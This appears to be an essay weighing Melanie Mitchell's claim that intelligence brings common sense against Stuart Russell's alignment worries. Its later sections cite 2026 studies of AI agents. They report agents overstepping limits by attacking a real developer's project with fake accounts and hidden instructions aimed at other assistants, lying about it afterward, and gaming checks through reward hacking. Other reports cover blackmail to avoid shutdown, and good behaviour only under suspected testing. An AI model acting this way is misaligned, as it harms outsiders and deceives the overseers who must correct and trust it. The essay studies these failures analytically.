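Mitchell and Russell argued about common sense on *The Munk Debates* podcast in February 2021. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), Russell defended the motion that the quest for "true AI" is among the great existential risks of our time. The Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Mitchell sat, reports that he compared AI to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and so lost his food and his family. A machine with one fixed objective, such as getting people to click on a web page, treats everything else as if it did not matter.

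Mitchell replied that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean even when our instructions are incomplete. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a listener's account, she said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to do some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so calling its intelligence superhuman would be a mistake. Russell answered that a powerful system could pursue harmful goals as well as good ones, and that it is very hard to write down what we mean by "good" in a single objective.

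The listener concluded that Russell and Mitchell meant different things by "intelligent". Russell meant able to steer the future towards a wide variety of goals, and Mitchell meant something closer to friendly and helpful. If they disagreed only about the word, Mitchell could win that argument without reducing the danger. But she also claims that a machine could not become that good at steering the future without common sense.

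Russell can accept that claim, because common sense includes knowing what people want, and a machine can know this without caring about it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that any program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the machine may well understand them, but that they are "none of its concern".

Suppose the climate system compares two plans. It could replace the world's power stations and plant forests, which would take many decades and depend on governments keeping their promises. Or it could kill everyone, after which nobody would burn fuel again. The system understands people very well and correctly predicts that the second plan would horrify them. If its objective mentions only carbon dioxide, their horror doesn't count against the plan, except that they would try to switch the system off. That gives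 the system a reason to act in secret, so understanding people better would make it more dangerous.

This reply assumes that the objective is separate from the machine's understanding, and Mitchell can reasonably question that. Her Quanta Magazine column begins with an old computer that had a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". If she mistyped something, she could enter DWIM, and the computer would guess what she had meant, often correctly. A machine built to do what people mean, and that understood them far better than that computer did, would know that nobody who asks for less carbon dioxide is asking for a massacre. Its understanding would affect its goal, so the climate example is weak as a story about a misunderstood instruction.

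The worry about superintelligence is stronger when the wrong goal comes from training rather than from an instruction. A commenter on the debate allowed that a capable AI would probably distinguish what we say from what we mean in our instructions, but doubted that it would correct its own underlying goals in the same way. People often keep their own desires even when they understand perfectly well that their parents wanted them to want something else. A machine that training has left with the wrong goal may likewise understand what its developers intended and still pursue its own goal.

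Harris gave Mitchell a subtler version of the climate example, in which the machine finds a convoluted solution whose harm nobody foresees. She called this "a good counter-argument" and offered Bitcoin as another example. Its creators wanted to decentralise money, and she doubted they had foreseen how much energy it would use. She thought unintelligent machines with too much autonomy were the more pressing concern. But Bitcoin's creators were brilliant people with ordinary common sense, so her example also suggests that common sense offers little protection against side effects on this scale.

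### Emotions as a source of danger

Harris also asked whether sociopaths were a counterexample. Mitchell said no, because sociopaths have emotions and social lives and grew up among other people, though they have "some kind of deficit". This is a fair defence of her claim that intelligence needs these things. But sociopaths have everything on her list, including selfhood, autonomy and common sense, and as she acknowledged, they can do great damage. So an AI could be integrated in the way she describes and still be too dangerous to trust with superhuman abilities.

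Mitchell could answer that most people are not sociopaths, so an AI that grew up as children do would probably turn out all right. But children start with a human brain, and the same upbringing would not socialize a crocodile. Bengio worries that engineers will reproduce our intellectual abilities without all the "guardrails" that evolution gave us. Harris asked Mitchell whether a badly raised superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence. "It's possible," she said, adding that she considered the risk very distant.

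Emotions and selfhood could make a machine more dangerous. The paperclip maker avoids being switched off only because that would stop it from making paperclips. A machine with a strong sense of self might want to survive for its own sake, and might resent its owners or want its freedom. Mitchell says such a system would be no more passive than a child. The culture she expects to temper its goals also includes tribal loyalty and revenge.

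Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, takes nearly the opposite view from Mitchell, although they were on the same side in a second Munk Debate in June 2023. LeCun told The Hub that people want to dominate one another because they evolved in hierarchical groups, whereas orangutans did not and have no such desire. On his view, engineers can therefore build intelligent machines that don't want to dominate anyone. This is reassuring only if intelligence and motives are independent, a claim known as the orthogonality thesis, which Mitchell rejects. Russell replies to LeCun that a machine will try to protect itself even if nobody builds in a survival instinct, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

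### Minds unlike ours

*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* accuses Mitchell of committing her own third fallacy by describing machines as if they were people. It argues that human reasoning is mixed with bias and emotion, but an artificial mind's reasoning need not be. Its example is an imaginary paperclip maximiser that has trained only on simulated physics and can affect the world only by moving clouds. The machine discovers that placing clouds in exactly 1,000 places will triple paperclip production, and no human can see why. The review concludes that such a machine would need an accurate model of the world, but not human values.

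The example shows that we can describe such a mind, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires, but not that anyone could build one. To predict how clouds affect paperclip factories, the machine would have to predict what farmers, shippers and customers do in the rain, and nobody knows how to predict this from physics alone. A machine that learned it from human records would again be in contact with human culture.

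The reviewer's other point, about bias, is better. Systems that learn from human data pick up human biases by default, and a whole field of research is trying to remove them. If general intelligence does need biases and cultural knowledge, machines will get them without special effort. That undermines Mitchell's view that integration makes AI harder to build, though it rather supports her view that AI systems will take their values from the society around them.

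### Goals that nobody inserted

In her Quanta Magazine column, Mitchell says that the paperclip argument depends on the idea that people could "insert" any goal into a superintelligent machine, which would otherwise have no goals. Some AI-risk writers reply that they don't assume this. Developers adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well, without writing a goal into it, so they can't be sure what goal this process has given it. These writers think a large part of the danger is that nobody knows how to insert a goal.

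The assumption does appear in Russell's own work. He had warned of what happens "if we insert the wrong objective", and in what he calls the standard model, people specify a fixed objective. But he rejects that model and wants engineers to replace it. He and Mitchell both reject the idea of a superintelligent machine with a fixed objective, he because he thinks it would be a catastrophe and she because she doubts that it could exist.

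They also disagree about what should replace it. Many alignment researchers favour inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and infers what they value. Mitchell thinks its supporters underestimate how complicated values are. For example, we want an AI system to be truthful, but also to hold back some truths to protect someone's privacy or safety. She thinks machines will have to grasp humanlike concepts before they can learn values like these. This is an argument that alignment is hard, which the people she criticises have also been saying.

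Some of those people now agree with Mitchell that the early picture of a "purely rational" machine was misguided. In his 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued for taking the risk seriously without relying on that picture. He argues that people will probably build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with ours, and that they will end up in control of humanity's future. He treats intelligence as the ability to do well at a wide range of cognitive tasks. The goals come from training, which rewards behaviour and may produce motives the designers never intended, just as evolution gave people a desire for sex that persists even when they use contraception.

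None of this requires the machine to be free of emotion or bias. People have both, and they have still wiped out other species, often as a by-product of pursuing other goals. Mitchell's best reply is to Ngo's claim that the machine's goals will conflict with ours, because a machine shaped by human culture might develop goals much like our own. Whether it does depends on how the training goes, not on whether intelligence is integrated.

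Mitchell's reasons for reassurance have also changed. In 2019 she expected intelligent machines to be safe because they would grow up with human values. In 2023 she told The Hub that existing systems "have no desires", and that people misusing AI was the only plausible route to catastrophe. She could be right both times, since she was talking about different machines. But there could also be machines in between, with enough autonomy to pursue their own goals and too little of the upbringing that is supposed to temper those goals. Her argument rules these out only if a machine must acquire humane values before it can become generally capable.

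## Whether capable AI systems have human common sense and restraint

If general intelligence cannot be separated from common sense, values and social judgment, we should expect machines to acquire all of these together, and the most capable ones to show restraint where a decent person would. This can't yet be tested on a superintelligence, but the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 are capable enough for a partial test.

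### What models learn from human writing

A language model learns about human life by guessing the next word. In The Yale Review, Mitchell gives the example of a sentence that begins "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". "Deserved" is a good guess for the next word and "grapes" is a bad one. After each guess, a separate program adjusts the strengths of the connections in the model's network so that the right word becomes more likely. To do well on sentences like this, the model has to learn that professors grade students, that a grade can be unfair and that students hope for good ones. It learns prejudices the same way. If most of the professors in its training text are men, it will learn to predict "he" for a professor.

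A network at this stage has absorbed a great deal of human culture, but it does not reliably behave well. Mitchell mentions "disasters with early chatbots", which showed developers that they had to train models further. In this training, workers compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. It also learns to be friendly, to refuse requests for dangerous information and to avoid toxic language. This fits the integration claim only in part, because knowledge of human values came with general ability, as Mitchell would expect, but good behaviour required separate training.

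Emotions are harder to assess. When Chlapanis and colleagues strengthened features inside Gemma models, this affected which properties the models listed for a word. But a model could get better at listing the feelings that go with "injustice" without being disturbed by any injustice.

### Jagged intelligence

Mitchell's essay is mainly about "jagged intelligence", which means excellent performance on some problems alongside surprising failures on similar ones. She illustrates it with a school arithmetic problem to which Apple researchers added an irrelevant detail. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions than on the originals.

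Those models are old by now, but a stranger example dates from 2026. During a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software developer's project. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AISI researchers later asked the model whether the developer was real, 12% of its responses cited the date as evidence of a simulation. In those responses, the model took the 2026 date for an invented future, although Anthropic had released it in June of that year. Yet the same model had been able to plan a deception involving several fake identities.

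The unevenness of AI models' abilities supports Mitchell's view that they do not understand the world as people do, but it weakens her case against superintelligence. She writes that in people one skill often predicts similar skills, and that in AI it does not. So a machine can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people, and it is not obvious why common sense should be an exception.

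In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) think we should expect AI to be "strange", combining superhuman and subhuman abilities in a pattern unfamiliar to us. They treat general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Since there is no neutral way to decide how much each goal and environment should count, they deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. People look versatile partly because we judge by tasks that suit us. We can't work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads, and we are far less capable than dolphins in the sea. A machine may therefore fail at something obvious to us and still have outstanding general intelligence. By the same reasoning, we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from a high IQ test score.

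Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that odd errors alone don't disprove general intelligence. This doesn't excuse every failure, because a system that failed at many kinds of tasks would be less general by their definition.

Their view also makes Bostrom's definition of superintelligence less useful as a warning sign. A strange intelligence might be far better than people at hacking or persuasion without ever surpassing them in practically every field. Its weaknesses might help people catch it before it does harm, but it might also lack the judgment that would have held it back.

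### An attack on a stranger

In the July 2026 test, AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a developer's project, created fake accounts to press the developer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) reported that the attack did no real-world harm. Semafor pointed out that the model then lied to people by calling the attack an innocent mistake, although Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, says it should "basically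 never directly lie or actively deceive".

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so perhaps it had mistaken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the attack in a simulator with no internet connection. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before the malicious code went in and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

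With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But when the researchers let it carry on, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25. A direct ban restrained the model far better than information that its victim was real, whereas a person with ordinary social judgment would not need the ban.

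Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also attacked frequently in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behavior in only three models, including Mythos 5.

The models considered the harm and went ahead anyway in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model. In the rest, they showed no sign of thinking about it. Chlapanis and colleagues had found something similar with abstract words, where models had information that they used only when asked a direct question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's training in good behaviour may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, which would make the models' restraint uneven, like their abilities.

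### A humanlike bias

Mythos 5 also reasoned badly about whether the developer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave. The most common, in 90% of responses, was that the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant was bait, though many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mere confusion would presumably have led to some mistakes in the other direction, and less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these mistakes.

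The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", a common human failing. It also casts some doubt on the date example, because the model may have used 2026 as an excuse. The researchers suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but their evidence is indirect. Anthropic investigated the biased reasoning in a similar incident of its own and could not identify a single root cause. So a machine may develop a humanlike bias without copying it from human writing.

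Mitchell counts people's biases as part of their intelligence, but this bias helped a model ignore a norm it could state correctly.

### Whether abler models behave better

AISI also put eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
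|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
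| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |

If restraint came with general ability, these rates should fall as models improve, but OpenAI's rose with each model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes Astra, the newest of the three, creating fake identities to deceive developers. GPT-5.5's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because it was held back mostly by difficulty rather than scruples. However, Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it saw were fabricated. It might act differently if it believed the situation was real.

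Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5, which might support the integration claim. But they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from this suspicion. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is watching does have social judgment, but not necessarily good values.

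Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat on ordinary work. The security startup Gray Swan gives agents 25 scenarios and counts the runs in which they cheat, a behaviour known as reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The highest rate Faisal reports is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

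The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, although all these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Human culture in the training data evidently does not determine how a model will behave. Mitchell could point out that the seven models that cheated least all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, so perhaps ability and restraint tend to rise together. But developers also train models specifically not to cheat, and the ranking does not show how much of the restraint comes from that training and how much from greater ability.

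### Learning from other agents

Mitchell expects machines to acquire their values by living in a society. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 AI agents to study what they pick up from one another. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work and could cheat to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. When such agents later worked on a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat on the record.

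Disapproval did little to stop the cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This is a kind of social learning, but the agents picked up their neighbours' behaviour and largely ignored the group's disapproval. Agents raised among people might do better. But as more agents work in teams, much of the society they learn from will be other agents.

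### Why none of these is a paperclip maker

In *Why AI Chatbots Lie to Us*, a July 2025 column in Science, Mitchell explained misconduct by chatbots without supposing that they have hidden motives. A colleague had asked Claude to collect data from a website, and it returned neatly formatted data that it had made up. She traced such behaviour to training, in which models learn to play a role from human writing and to please people from human ratings. Her explanation would also cover some of AISI's other results. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a set of cybersecurity tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

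Writers on AI risk see the same behavior as a sign that training rewards success and gives models aims their developers did not intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, collected evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to them in their reasoning. It is hard to explain such cases by saying that the agents misunderstood their instructions.

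Role-playing explains some cases better than others. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. The setting resembles a thriller, and a model trained on many thrillers might well continue the plot. Deleting another team's file to free up storage does not resemble any particular story, so the risk writers' explanation seems better there. The Mythos 5 case falls somewhere in between. The model may have been playing a hacker in a game, but it was using real tools, and the developer was not part of the game.

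Mitchell also mentions scholars who prefer to compare language models to libraries, markets or the printing press rather than to individual minds. On their view, it is odd to ask whether a model has restraint. The comparison is useful for a chatbot that answers questions, but less useful for a system that can take actions such as opening fake accounts.

These systems all differ from Bostrom's paperclip maker, which has a final goal that it would defend against any ban, and enough ability to succeed. Mythos 5 was pursuing a task people had given it, which would have ended once it found the data. It did not try to gather resources without limit, and a plain ban usually stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues think its biased reasoning probably served the assigned task rather than some other motive, though they admit this is difficult to analyse.

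But the paperclip story also requires a machine that can do many difficult things, can tell that its plan would hurt people, and carries it out anyway. Some of the replays come close to this, though with far less capable models. Russell's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it was once supported only by argument, but researchers have now observed a model that could state a norm and did not follow it.

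This counts against Mitchell's 2019 expectation that an intelligent machine's common sense and values would temper how it pursued its goals. She could reply that Mythos 5's abilities are too uneven for it to be generally intelligent, so her prediction never covered it. That reply would protect the integration claim but make it much less reassuring, because a machine can attack a stranger's software without meeting her standard of intelligence.
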